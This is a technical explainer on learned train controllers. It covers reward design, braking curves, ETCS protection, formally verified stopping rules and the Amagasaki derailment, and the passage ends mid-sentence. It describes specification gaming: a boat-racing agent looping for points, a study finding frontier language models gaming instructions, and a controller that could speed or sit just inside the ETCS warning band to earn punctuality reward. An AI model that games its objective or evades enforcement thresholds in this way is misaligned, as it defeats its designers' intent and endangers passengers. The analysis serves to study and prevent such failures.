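# Specification gaming and the overspeed problem: how learned train controllers can meet on-time objectives while breaking speed limits

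## How trains are driven automatically and how a controller learns

Automatic train operation (ATO), used on many metros, controls a train's traction and brakes between stations in place of a human driver. Most ATO systems follow a speed curve that a computer calculates before the run. Since at least 2014, researchers have also built learned controllers, programs that learn to drive through reinforcement learning instead of following hand-written instructions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its behaviour to get a higher numerical score. For a train, the score usually covers punctuality, energy use and a smooth ride.

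A train that ignores speed limits arrives sooner, so training for punctuality can produce a controller that breaks the limits if the score does not account for them properly. Overspeed means running faster than the limit in force at the train's position. A controller that overspeeds to score well on the objective as written, while defeating what the designer wanted, is doing what AI researchers call specification gaming.

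### The driving task

A timetable sets when a train leaves one station and when it should reach the next, and sometimes a window for passing a junction in between. Planners allow more time than the fastest possible run would take. This extra time, called the running time supplement, absorbs delays. When there are no delays, it allows the train to run more gently.

Using those spare seconds saves a lot of energy. *Smart Train Operation Algorithms based on Expert Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2020) compares schedules for manual driving on a 1,280 m section of Beijing's Yizhuang Line. It reports that a 95-second schedule took 38 per cent more energy than the normal 101-second schedule, and a 115-second schedule took 45 per cent less. It counts a train as punctual if it arrives within three seconds of the planned time.

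Speed limits change along a route. Some are permanent, such as those on sharp curves, and others are temporary, such as those around track work. For example, a metro train of 337.8 tonnes might be cruising at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a 500 m stretch with a limit of 12.5 m/s (45 km/h). It brakes and accelerates at 1.0 m/s², the maximum that Zhou and colleagues set for the Yizhuang Line. To obey the limit, the driver has to brake before the stretch begins, stay at or below 12.5 m/s until the train has cleared it, and then accelerate back to 20 m/s. Holding 20 m/s throughout would break the limit but get the train to the next station earlier.

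Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train. According to *Enhanced intelligent train operation algorithms for metro train based on expert system* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025), ATO issues all the traction and braking commands under normal conditions, so that the train runs on time and stops in the right place, generally to within 30 cm where the platform has doors. A separate system, automatic train protection (ATP), compares the train's speed with the permitted speed and applies the brakes if the train goes too fast, whatever ATO has commanded.

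ATO designers plan around that intervention. *Driving the future of autonomous train operation*, by Idrovo, Zabalegui and colleagues, lists four driving functions in the European specification for ATO. One computes the highest speed the train can reach without an intervention from the European Train Control System, which supplies the protection. The other three plan the stop, find an energy-efficient speed that keeps to the timetable, and turn the result into traction and brake commands. Huang and colleagues similarly require their controller to choose its next driving mode early enough, given the next speed limit, to avoid triggering ATP.

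A learned controller replaces automatic train operation (ATO) and leaves automatic train protection (ATP) in place. ATP limits the harm a bad controller can do, but the controller can still perform badly, because ATP interventions are disruptive and, depending on the ATP thresholds, a train may run slightly above the posted limit without triggering one.

### The equation of motion and the four driving modes

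Researchers commonly treat the train as a single mass, to which Newton's second law applies:

$$m(1+\eta)\,\frac{dv}{dt} = F - B - R(v) - mg\sin\alpha(s)$$

Here $m$ is the mass of the train, $v$ its speed and $s$ its position. $F$ is the traction force and $B$ the braking force. The factor $\eta$ accounts for the inertia of the spinning wheels and motors. The running resistance $R(v) = a + bv + cv^2$ grows with speed, and engineers estimate its coefficients from tests on each type of train. The last term is the pull of gravity on a slope of angle $\alpha$. On a climb of one in a hundred, it reduces the acceleration by almost 0.1 m/s², a tenth of the example train's maximum.

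Because the model treats the train as a single point, it cannot represent a train with its front half on a slope and its rear half on the flat. It also leaves out the drag of curves and the forces between cars, which Zhou and colleagues add.

Speed limits and gradients depend on where the train is, so *Train trajectory optimization for improved on-time arrival under parametric uncertainty* (Wang, Trivella and colleagues, 2020) describes the train's motion as a function of distance rather than time. Time then follows from $dt/ds = 1/v$. Each metre takes $1/v$ seconds, so any limit that forces the train to slow down also adds to its travel time.

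The classical problem, studied since the 1960s, is to find the traction and braking that use the least energy while the train still arrives on schedule. The usual tool is Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem from optimal control theory, the mathematics of controlling a system to minimize a chosen quantity. For a train that recovers no energy from braking, the principle implies that the best action depends only on a quantity $p$, the traction energy that one extra joule of kinetic energy now would save over the rest of the run, for a fixed arrival time.

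- Full traction, when $p > 1$. A joule of motion is worth more than the joule of traction that buys it.
- Cruising, when $p = 1$. The train holds its speed, with just enough traction to balance resistance.
- Coasting, when $0 < p < 1$. Motion is worth less than it costs but is still worth something, so the train neither buys more nor throws any away. It rolls with traction and brakes off.
- Full braking, when $p < 0$. The train is carrying speed that it has to get rid of.

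(There is a borderline case at $p = 0$, where a train on a downhill stretch uses partial braking to hold its speed at the limit.)

On a long flat run with enough spare time, the best drive uses these four modes in the order listed. Where speed limits and gradients change, it still consists of the same modes, but their order and the switching points depend on the line. Wang, Trivella and colleagues call finding those points very difficult except in simple cases, such as a flat track with one speed limit.

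In this classical work, the speed limit is a constraint separate from the objective. For example, *An Improved Whale Optimization Algorithm via Angle Penalized Distance for Automatic Train* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2025) minimises energy use, discomfort, lateness and stopping error, and separately requires $0 \le v(x) \le v_{\text{lim}}(x)$ at every position $x$. A speed curve that breaks the limit at any point is ruled out, however much time or energy it would save.

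### Learning to drive by trial and error

Reinforcement learning addresses the same problem through practice. The learner receives a description of the situation (the state), chooses an action, and gets back a number (the reward). It repeats this cycle many times.

Zhou and colleagues define the state as the train's position and speed. Huang and colleagues add the time left until the planned arrival, which seems a clear improvement, because without it a late train and an early train at the same place and speed are in the same state. In Zhou's version, the action is an acceleration between −1 and 1 m/s². The reward falls as energy use, jerky driving and lateness increase, and the designer chooses the weight of each.

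The policy, written $\pi$, is the controller's rule for choosing actions. It gives each possible action a probability in each state. In both of these studies it is a bell curve over actions, and a neural network computes its centre and spread. Training changes the network so as to raise the expected total of the rewards over a run:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

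The reward at step $t$ is $r_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Zhou and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of its full value, and one 500 steps ahead for less than 1 per cent. The length of a step therefore affects how much a penalty for late arrival counts at departure. On a 100-second run, the penalty keeps more than a third of its weight if each step lasts one second, but less than 1 per cent if each step lasts a fifth of a second.

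Training takes place in a simulator built on the equation of motion, where a beginner's mistakes damage nothing. Each practice run in Zhou's study starts with the train at rest in the first station. The network proposes an acceleration, and the program adds random noise to it so that the learner also tries things it would not otherwise do. The simulator moves the train forward one step and returns the new state and the reward. The program stores this experience and uses random batches of 256 stored steps to update two networks. One estimates how much total reward will follow from a given action in a given state, and the other, which does the driving, shifts towards actions with higher estimates. (That is the scheme for one of the study's two controllers; the other merges the two jobs into a single network.)

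Scores stabilised after about 1,050 practice runs. On the 101-second schedule, the better of the two controllers used 11.7 per cent less energy than the best human run in the records and reached a slightly lower top speed.

In the reported tests, hand-written rules kept every controller in that study within the speed limits. The controllers didn't learn this from the reward, which had no term for overspeed. The rules checked each proposed acceleration before the simulator carried it out, and one of them called for maximum braking whenever the train reached a safe speed calculated from the next limit.

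Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for using reinforcement learning instead of classical optimisation. Some of its algorithms can set the acceleration continuously instead of picking from a few fixed levels, and it takes account of how an action now affects the rest of the run. Neither is a very persuasive reason to prefer it, because classical methods can do both.

Uncertainty is a stronger reason to use a method that learns. Wang, Trivella and colleagues point out that the available traction varies with the grip between wheel and rail and with the supply voltage, and that resistance varies with the weather. A speed curve computed from wrong estimates can be wasteful or even impossible to follow. A delay to one train can also change the trip time that another has to keep, and a speed curve computed for the old schedule does not adjust by itself. Some classical methods need more than a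 minute to reach a decision, which is too slow for a train already moving. A method that learns does its heavy computation before the run. The method Wang, Trivella and colleagues use, approximate dynamic programming, is a close relative of reinforcement learning. During the run, it looks up driving advice in a table in a few milliseconds.

Lower energy use under ideal conditions is not one of a learned controller's advantages. Mingyu Lyu and Masafumi Miyatake tested a learned controller in simulation on sections of about two kilometres. According to Sophia University's *Researchers develop a new reinforcement learning framework for precise, real-time, and sustainable* (2026), dynamic programming, a classical method, reached the theoretical minimum energy use, and the learned controller came close while running fast enough for real-time use.

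In basic reinforcement learning, however, the designer can specify what the controller should do only through the reward. The speed limit is no longer a constraint separate from the objective unless somebody adds it as one.

### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In the best-known case, described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course but get no direct reward for progress towards the finish. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared.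 Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the program scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the specification, not the learning algorithm. They add that a better algorithm can make matters worse, since it may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss. The problem persists in newer systems. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that every frontier language model tested gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most of eight settings.

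A train controller's loophole is much easier to find than the boat's. The boat had to discover a lagoon, whereas the train holds 20 m/s through the 500 m stretch unless its controller learns to brake for it.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into mathematics under its other common name, reward hacking. They compare two reward functions: the proxy, which the learner actually receives, and the true reward, which captures what the designer wants. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the value of a policy under the proxy and $J_2(\pi)$ its value under the true reward. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies $\Pi$ and an environment, if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in $\Pi$ such that

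$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

The condition holds if at least one change of policy improves the score but makes the real outcome worse. In the train example, policy $\pi$ slows to 12.5 m/s for the restriction and arrives a little late, while $\pi'$ holds 20 m/s and arrives on time. $\pi'$ scores higher on a proxy that counts only punctuality, but a designer who wants the limit obeyed prefers $\pi$.

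Skalse and colleagues then found that hardly any proxies are free of this problem if the learner may use any policy, including ones that choose at random. Either the proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two must give every policy the same value. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each action multiplied by how often the policy takes it (with later occasions discounted). Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these frequencies, and a policy's value rises as its frequencies move in that direction. If two reward functions have even slightly different directions, some change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other, and the learner can make that change because every policy is allowed.

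The result is different for any finite set of policies, where some proxies are safe in this sense without being trivial copies of the true reward. This matters for trains because a designer can restrict what the controller can do as well as improve its reward. If no available policy can exceed 12.5 m/s in the restricted stretch, $\pi'$ is no longer one of the policies being compared, although other undesirable pairs may remain.

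The definition is strict because it considers only whether a harmful improvement exists, not whether training would find it. Skalse and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody can reliably predict the path training takes, but they accept that it makes their conclusions conservative. Critics think the definition is too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that nearly every proxy fails the test, so it cannot separate reasonable proxies from absurd ones. It also argues that a good definition needs a threshold of true reward below which an outcome counts as hacking.

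The railway already sets such a threshold for train speed and posts it beside the track, though for many other tasks one would be hard to choose. But the limit applies from the first metre of the restricted stretch, so a train that arrives at 20 m/s where the limit is 12.5 m/s will break it however hard it then brakes.

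## Turning a speed limit into a bound the train can keep

A train can be within the current speed limit and already certain to break the next one. Suppose the example train is travelling at 20 m/s, which is within the limit, fifty metres before the restricted stretch. Even if it brakes fully from that point, it will enter the stretch at 17.3 m/s, where the limit is 12.5 m/s. A controller, and any system that supervises it, therefore needs a speed bound that accounts for the limits ahead as well as the limit at the train's present position.

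### The braking curve

Suppose the brakes slow the train at a constant rate $b$. In a short time $dt$ the speed changes by $-b\,dt$ while the train covers a distance $ds = v\,dt$, so $v\,dv = -b\,ds$. Adding this up from the train's present position to the start of the lower limit, a distance $d$ ahead, gives

$$v^2 = v_{\text{limit}}^2 + 2bd$$

Here $v$ is the highest speed from which the train can still slow to $v_{\text{limit}}$ within the distance $d$. Plotting $v$ against position gives the braking curve. A train above the curve can no longer slow down in time to obey the next limit.

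For the example train, $d = (20^2 - 12.5^2)/(2 \times 1.0)$, or about 122 m. The train has to start braking at least that far before the restricted stretch, and the slowdown takes 7.5 seconds. The curve allows 18.9 m/s at 100 m from the stretch, 16.6 m/s at 60 m and 14.7 m/s at 30 m.

A check that looks only 30 m ahead detects the lower limit when the train is 30 m away and still doing 20 m/s. Full braking from there gets the speed down to 18.4 m/s (66 km/h) at the start of the stretch, and the train stays over the limit for another 92 m, or about six seconds. If the brakes take two seconds to act, the train enters the stretch still doing 20 m/s. Without that delay, the 30 m check would be adequate for a train doing 14.7 m/s or less. Making the check longer helps only up to a point, because the braking distance depends on the square of the speed. From 25 m/s the same slowdown needs 234 m,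 almost twice as much as from 20 m/s.

A later limit can restrict the train's current speed more than the nearest one does. Suppose there is a limit of 18 m/s 50 m ahead and one of 5 m/s 150 m ahead. The first allows the train 20.6 m/s now, but the second allows only 18.0 m/s. The bound at any position is therefore the lowest of the limit in force there and the braking-curve speeds for all limits ahead, with the next station stop counted as a limit of zero. A rule that uses only the next limit, like the one in Zhou and colleagues' study, is sufficient only where no later limit requires a lower speed now.

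### Slow brakes, slopes and bad data

The figure of 122 m assumes level track and brakes that act instantly. If the brakes take two seconds to act, the train covers another 40 m at 20 m/s, and the total rises to 162 m. In real brakes the force builds up gradually, which has much the same effect. If it rises steadily to its full value over four seconds, the train needs 161 m, so engineers can treat the buildup as a delay of about two seconds.

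On a 2 per cent downhill slope, gravity reduces the train's braking deceleration by 0.196 m/s², to 0.804 m/s². The train then needs about 152 m to brake if there is no delay. With the delay as well, it needs 202 m, which is 10 m more than adding the two effects separately would give. The difference arises because the train picks up speed before the brakes act, then has to lose that extra speed at the reduced deceleration.

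Measurement errors have similar effects. The table shows how far ahead the example train needs to brake in each case, and how fast it will enter the restricted stretch if its controller assumes ideal conditions and starts braking 122 m ahead. The speed error is one that the European Train Control System allows for at 100 km/h, and the position error is illustrative.

| Condition | Braking distance needed | Speed at the start of the stretch if braking begins at 122 m |
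|---|---|---|
| Level track, instant brakes | 122 m | 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) |
| True speed 3.49% above the reading | 136 m | 13.6 m/s (49 km/h) |
| Train 20 m further on than its estimated position | 142 m | 14.0 m/s (50 km/h) |
| 2% downhill | 152 m | 14.3 m/s (51 km/h) |
| Brakes take 2 s to act | 162 m | 15.4 m/s (55 km/h) |
| 2% downhill and 2 s delay | 202 m | 16.9 m/s (61 km/h) |

None of these overspeeds involves specification gaming. A learned controller that obeyed every limit in a simulator with ideal brakes would break this one on a real slope, because it learned to brake too late.

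The obvious remedy is to brake earlier, but that lengthens the trip. If the example train always allows 202 m to slow down and conditions turn out to be ideal, it reaches 12.5 m/s about 80 m too soon and loses 2.4 seconds. Braking this early just once could use up most of the three-second punctuality allowance in Zhou and colleagues' study.

### How train protection enforces the curve

Automatic train protection (ATP) performs a version of this calculation throughout the run. The European Train Control System (ETCS) is one example whose method is public. According to the European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), the on-board computer starts from each lower limit or stopping point and works backwards along the curve the train would follow under emergency braking. Several times a second, it also calculates how far the train would travel if the emergency brake were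 ordered now. That calculation assumes that the true speed exceeds the measured speed by the permitted error, and that an accelerating train keeps accelerating until the brakes take hold, which is the worst case.

This gives the last point at which emergency braking will still be in time. ETCS places its other thresholds ahead of that point, and an approaching train meets them in this order:

- **Indication.** The display tells the driver to get ready to brake. In the agency's passenger-train examples it comes nine seconds before the next threshold.
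- **Permitted speed.** The driver should stay at or below this speed, which falls as the train approaches the lower limit.
- **Warning.** An alarm sounds because the train has gone over the permitted speed.
- **Service brake intervention.** ETCS applies the ordinary brakes. This step is optional, and railways use it to reduce the number of emergency stops, which can damage trains and track.
- **Emergency brake intervention.** ETCS takes over from the driver. Where there is no service brake step, this comes four seconds after the permitted speed.

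The specification sets its margins in seconds for the approach to a lower limit. At 20 m/s, a train travels 180 m in nine seconds and 80 m in four seconds. With ideal brakes, the example train would get its first indication about 380 m before the restricted stretch.

These times suit human reactions, but a computer doesn't need nine seconds' notice. For a learned controller, the four seconds between the permitted speed and the emergency brake matter more. In that band the train is already going too fast, but a system without the service brake step only warns. If only the intervention discourages speeding, training could teach the controller to drive inside the band.

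How much braking ETCS counts on is a separate question from when it intervenes. For trains with a fixed set of cars, the agency gives this formula for the deceleration that the calculation can safely use:

$$A_{\text{safe}} = A_{\text{nominal}} \times K_{\text{dry}} \times \left[K_{\text{wet}} + w\,(1 - K_{\text{wet}})\right]$$

$A_{\text{nominal}}$ is the deceleration the emergency brake achieves under reference conditions. $K_{\text{dry}}$ allows for worn or failed components, and its value depends on how confident the railway wants to be that the train will brake at least as hard as calculated. $K_{\text{wet}}$ allows for slippery rails. The weight $w$ runs from 0, which treats the rails as wet, to 1, which treats them as dry. The computer then adds the effect of the slope. The train operator supplies the two $K$ factors, and the track manager chooses the confidence level and $w$.

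Higher confidence requires assuming weaker braking. Figures from Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Germany's rail digitalisation programme, put $K_{\text{dry}}$ for one train at about 0.87 for 99.99 per cent confidence and about 0.58 for 99.9999999 per cent, with a still lower value in one speed range. Multiplying 0.58 by that train's wet-rail factor of 0.8 leaves less than half the nominal braking. If 1.0 m/s² were the nominal figure for the example train, the same factors would lengthen its braking distance from 122 m to about 263 m.

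The wet-rail factor is probably the weakest part of this. The agency says that braking on wet rails is still extremely difficult to model, so the factor comes from field tests of the equipment that stops wheels from sliding. The agency also warns that people often misunderstand the ETCS safety target of no more than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The target applies to the equipment that triggers the brakes, not to how well the brakes then work.

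In one of the agency's worked examples, a three-coach train running at 160 km/h down a 1 per cent slope gets its first indication 2,107 m before the point where it has to stop. The driver's nine and four seconds account for 578 m. The train's brakes, at their nominal strength of roughly 1.2 to 1.3 m/s², could stop it on level track in about 800 m. Most of the remaining distance is allowance for the slope, slow brakes, measurement error and brakes that underperform. If the agency changes only how it describes the brakes, using braked weight percentage, a cruder measure that railways use for trains whose make-up varies, the distance rises by 357 m to 2,464 m.

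The calculation also uses position data. ETCS distinguishes the estimated position of the train's front from the furthest forward the front could be. The calculator described in the European Railway Agency's *ERA Braking curves tool handbook* (2024) lets engineers enter an area of reduced adhesion and a list of relocation balises, the track-mounted devices where a train updates its position.

Pessimistic assumptions in the braking calculation can cause unnecessary interventions under automatic driving. *ETCS Braking curves*, from the Czech signalling supplier AŽD, examines a case raised by the company's ATO engineers, in which a train brakes gently and steadily at a rate that will stop it 30 m short of its target. The analysis found that ETCS can intervene even when there is no need. AŽD (2024) attributes this to two assumptions that it thinks the calculation could drop: that the train's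 speed stays constant or rises before the emergency brake takes hold, and that the brake always needs the same time to build up. Neither fits a train that is already slowing with its brakes partly on. This is a supplier's view of a standard it would like to change, but the problem is real for a learned controller, because a reward for comfort encourages gentle, steady braking, and an emergency stop would be uncomfortable and delay the train.

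### Proving that a controller never overruns

A mathematical proof can show that a braking rule works in every case that satisfies the proof's assumptions, while tests cover only the cases somebody tried. Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer produced such a proof for freight trains in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*. They used a model from the US railway safety regulator that includes slopes, curves, running resistance and air brakes. Earlier proofs about train motion had each left out at least two of these.

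Their controller makes a decision at least once every $T$ seconds. Each time, it calculates how far the train would go if it accelerated as hard as possible until the next decision and then braked to a halt. If the train has more room than that, any acceleration or braking within its physical limits is allowed. If not, it must brake. The simplest version of the distance is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = vT + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+h)T^2 + \frac{\left(v + (a+h)T\right)^2}{2(b-h)}$$

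where $a$ is the greatest acceleration the engines can produce, $b$ the braking available at once and $h$ the pull of the steepest downhill slope on the line. The first two terms cover the interval before the next decision. The last is the braking curve again, with a target speed of zero and a higher starting speed.

The proof relies on the condition that the room left before the stopping point is always at least the braking distance. While the train brakes, its braking distance shrinks at least as fast as the room left. While it drives freely, the check has already ensured that even the worst choice leaves enough room at the next decision. So if the condition holds at the start, it always holds, and the train never passes its stopping point. Kabra and colleagues checked every step of the proof with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion.

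Their theorem covers stopping points, not speed limits. The same reasoning should carry over, but that would have to be proved. As an illustration, if the final halt is replaced with a slowdown to 12.5 m/s, the example train needs 163 m on level track, assuming it decides once a second and can accelerate at 1.0 m/s². Of that distance, 41 m allows for the worst case, in which the train accelerates for a full second before braking. Kabra and colleagues note that reaction times are typically about a second, but that train controllers often keep a decision in force for ten.

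The proof allows any choice while there is room, so it holds no matter how the choice is made. The verified rule can therefore serve as a shield, a component that checks each of an unverified controller's commands and replaces unsafe ones.

Slopes and air brakes make this difficult. A controller with a valid proof can still be unsafe if the proof left them out. On a downhill slope the brakes also have to work against gravity, so a stopping distance calculated for level track is too short. Air brakes add a delay that depends on the train, because the change in pressure has to spread along a pipe that runs its whole length. (For a 600 m freight train, one of the European Railway Agency's examples uses an equivalent delay of 12.8 seconds.) A controller can safely ignore air brakes, as the formula above does, if it relies only on the locomotives' immediate braking. Counting on the air brakes'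 full force from the first moment is dangerous. But ignoring them makes a train stop much too early, so Kabra and colleagues then proved tighter versions that account for the build-up of braking force.

Kabra and colleagues compared the result in simulation with an existing algorithm that estimates the stopping distance by calculating the motion in small steps. A loaded freight train of about 75 cars ran at 60 mph (97 km/h) through a dip, where a 0.5 per cent downhill slope gradually became an equal uphill one. They tried 400 stopping points. For 19 of them, the existing algorithm underestimated the distance because its approximation overestimated how much the uphill part would slow the train. At one of these points the train overran by 9 feet (about 3 m).

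The nine-foot overrun is small, and in practice the algorithm adds a generous safety margin, which prevented it in that test. But with the margin, the train stopped 2,021 feet (616 m) short, about twice the 1,000 feet that the performance target allows. The verified controller stopped 332 feet (101 m) short. The proof's practical benefit here was mostly efficiency, because a railway that can't calculate the stopping distance reliably needs a large margin, and a proved upper bound lets it use a smaller one.

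The guarantee applies only if the train begins with enough room to stop, the line's slopes and the rate at which they change stay within known bounds, and the locomotives can hold the train on the steepest slope. The last condition was not met in one simulation, where a stationary train with weak locomotives on a 3 per cent downhill slope rolled forward past its stopping point while its air brakes were still building up. No decision by the controller could have prevented this.

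The model also gives the controller the train's exact position and speed, so the measurement errors that ETCS allows for would need a separate margin. The mathematics uses exact numbers, whereas software rounds them, and Kabra and colleagues leave that difference to future work.

### The Amagasaki derailment

On 25 April 2005, a seven-car commuter train on the Fukuchiyama Line near Amagasaki, in western Japan, entered a curve with a 70 km/h limit at about 116 km/h. The first car tipped over and hit an apartment building, and the next four derailed. The driver and 106 passengers died, and 562 people were injured. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission, in its *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2007), reconstructed the run from the train's records.

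The limit before the curve was 120 km/h. Braking at 1.0 m/s², a train needs about 370 m to slow from 120 km/h to 70 km/h. The driver passed the point where he should have begun to brake for the curve, and then passed a signal at about 118 km/h, still within the limit there. He first braked inside the curve, about four seconds before the first car overturned.

The driver had overshot the stopping position at Itami, the previous stop, by about 72 m, and the train left there about 80 seconds late. It then reached 124 or 125 km/h, slightly over the line's maximum, and had made up about eight seconds by the next station.

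The Commission considers it likely that, as the train passed its braking point, the driver was listening to the conductor's radio call with the control centre and working out what he would say afterwards. It did not conclude that he took the curve too fast to save time. After leaving Itami, he had called the conductor on the intercom and asked him, in effect, to report a smaller overshoot. A passenger interrupted, and the conductor hung up. The conductor then told the control centre by radio that the overshoot was 8 m. The train passed its braking point at about the time the controller was repeating that figure back.

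He had reason to fear how his employer, JR West, treated mistakes. Drivers who overshot a station could face disciplinary action or retraining that some regarded as a punishment, and those who failed to report a mistake faced worse. This driver had been through the retraining and had told a friend that he couldn't see the point. The timetable left little time to make up delays. JR West had cut the standard running time on this part of the line three times, by 50 seconds in all, and the planned stop at one station was about five seconds too short, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Overview* of the report.

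The Commission treats the late braking as almost certainly the cause of the derailment and the driver's distraction as likely, but the role of JR West's management as only possible. A member of the Commission leaked information to JR West while the report was being prepared. The Japan Transport Safety Board, which replaced the Commission, later reviewed the report with a group that included survivors and bereaved relatives.

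The Board's *Commentary on the Accident Investigation Report* says that investigators found no driver who had tried to make up lost time by deliberately taking a curve far too fast. They did find another driver who had exceeded the limit on this same curve while worrying about retraining and thinking up excuses. So the pressure over delays and mistakes seems to have led to speeding by making drivers afraid and distracted.

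That makes Amagasaki poor evidence about learned controllers, which can't worry about losing a job or be distracted by the radio. A reward for punctuality would act on a controller much more directly. But the accident does show how little protection a speed limit gives when nothing enforces it, because slowing for this curve depended entirely on the driver remembering to brake.

Equipment that would have prevented the derailment already existed. Japan's automatic train stop systems could include a function that checks a train's speed before a curve and brakes if necessary. JR West was installing it on this line and expected to switch it on in June 2005, after a late investment decision had delayed the work. A simple formula showed that a train would overturn on the curve at 104 km/h, well below the 120 km/h allowed just before it. The Commission concluded that the curve should have had priority.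 It also accepted that JR West might not easily have seen the work as urgent, because the comparable derailments the company knew of involved freight trains and killed nobody. The government made such protection compulsory in 2006, and by March 2007 railways had installed it on 2,254 curves.

The same driver's train had passed through a protected curve less than an hour before the accident. On the approach to Kashima station, where the limit was 65 km/h, the driver was already braking when the system applied the full service brake for just under two seconds. The train entered the curve at about the limit. The driver might well have slowed down enough without the system, so this does not clearly demonstrate what was missing at Amagasaki. The speed-limit data for that line also contained errors, which set off the brakes about three times a day in that direction.

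Other data on the train were wrong. At around 120 km/h, the speedometer in the leading car could read about 4 km/h too low. On trains of this type, the braking distance at the same brake handle position grew by about 10 per cent whenever the regenerative brakes, which turn the train's motion into electricity, cut out. Drivers had repeatedly complained about faulty speedometers in other cars, but JR West had kept those cars in service. The company could have discovered the wrong speed limits just as easily from the records of those brake applications, but it corrected them only after the derailment.

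## Writing the objective: why punctuality, energy and comfort can all favour speeding

Even with a correct speed bound, a learned controller has an incentive to stay under it only if the reward provides one. The reward usually has terms for punctuality, energy use and comfort. *Optimizing Train Driving to Minimize the Electricity Cost of an Entire Railway* (2026) finds that optimisation on high-speed lines focuses almost exclusively on energy and punctuality. All three goals are sensible, but each can favour ignoring a speed restriction as the train approaches it.

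### Four published rewards

Zhou and colleagues give their metro controller this reward at each step:

$$r = -0.13\,\Delta I_e - 30\,e - 10\,\Delta I_c - 400\,D - 70\,D\,|t-T|$$

$\Delta I_e$ is the energy used in the step per kilogram of train. $e$ is 1 in every step after the planned arrival time $T$, and 0 before it. $\Delta I_c$ is the rate at which the acceleration changes (the jerk), counted only when it exceeds 0.30 m/s³. $D$ switches from 0 to 1 when the train reaches its destination, so the last term is a penalty of 70 points for each second early or late.

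The ratio between the weights matters more than their size. The penalty for one second of lateness is 70 points, while the better controller's energy penalty for the whole 101-second run is about 67. Energy therefore determines which run scores better only when the runs arrive at almost the same time.

The speed limit appears only in a separate safety index, which is 1 if the train stays within the limit throughout and 0 otherwise. Zhou and colleagues use this index to judge finished runs, not to train the controller. Because the index is pass-or-fail, no saving in energy can make up for a violation, but going 1 km/h over the limit for a second scores the same as going 27 km/h over for 25 seconds. Every controller in the study scored 1 in every test, but because of the hand-written rules, those scores do not measure how the networks would have driven alone.

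Zhao (2023), in *How to ensure a safe control strategy?*, simulated the 337.8-tonne train of the running example on Chengdu's Line 17. His reward subtracts 15 points for each second early or late, 10 for each abrupt change of acceleration, and 3 per unit of traction energy. It adds 3 points per unit of energy that the brakes recover. During the run, it also subtracts 25 times the gap between the train's current speed and the overall average speed. He leaves out a penalty for overspeed because a shield protects the train.

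Ning, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for High-Speed Train Trajectory Optimization*, score a run only when it ends:

$$r = -\frac{|t-T|}{T} - a\,\frac{E-E_0}{E_0}$$

Here $E$ is the traction energy, $E_0$ is the energy that a simpler rule-based method needs for the same schedule, and $a$ is a weight. Because the formula divides lateness by the planned time, being 18 seconds late lowers the reward by 0.02 on the paper's 900-second run but would lower it by 0.18 on a 101-second metro run. Using the same reward on a line with a different planned time would therefore change the balance between time and energy, even if the weights stayed the same.

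Liu and Meng (2025), in *Application of DDQN Algorithm to Optimization of Train Traction Control*, trained a controller for a 33.8 km high-speed section with a planned time of 590 seconds. Their reward includes a penalty for overspeed.

| Study | Punctuality | Energy | Comfort | Overspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 70 per second early or late, and 30 per step once late | Braking costs as much as traction | 10 × jerk, if above 0.30 m/s³ | No term |
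| Zhao | 15 per second early or late, and 25 × gap from average speed | Traction, less recovered energy | 10 per abrupt change | No term |
| Ning and colleagues | Deviation as a share of planned time | Traction only | No term | No term |
| Liu and Meng | Running time itself, with weight 3 | Traction only, with weight 0.01 | No term | 100, and the run ends |

A train may still be prevented from speeding when its objective has no overspeed term. Ning and colleagues' train follows the protection curve whenever the selected driving mode would exceed it. But a speed limit in the model of the train can still be left out of the learning algorithm. Zhao lists how eleven earlier studies dealt with overspeed, and two of them include the limit in the model but not in the description of the algorithm.

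Some newer designs still combine a reward with expert rules. In *Energy-Efficient Train Control Based on Energy Consumption Estimation Model*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust the controller's actions using expert experience, and report about 4.4 per cent less energy use than manual driving. They also replace the energy formula with a neural network that estimates consumption, so the energy term is itself a proxy. If the network underestimates consumption at speeds that were rare in its training data, the controller could learn to prefer those speeds, although the study does not report this happening.

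### What the example train gains by ignoring the limit

At 12.5 m/s the 500 m stretch takes 40 seconds, and at 20 m/s it takes 25, so ignoring the limit saves 15 seconds inside the stretch. Slowing down takes 7.5 seconds over 122 m that the train would otherwise cover in 6.1, and regaining speed costs the same again. That adds 2.8 seconds, for a total of about 18. (This treats the train as a point. A train 120 m long has to stay at 12.5 m/s until its rear has left the stretch, which costs another 3.6 seconds.)

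Slowing down also throws away kinetic energy that the train must then buy back:

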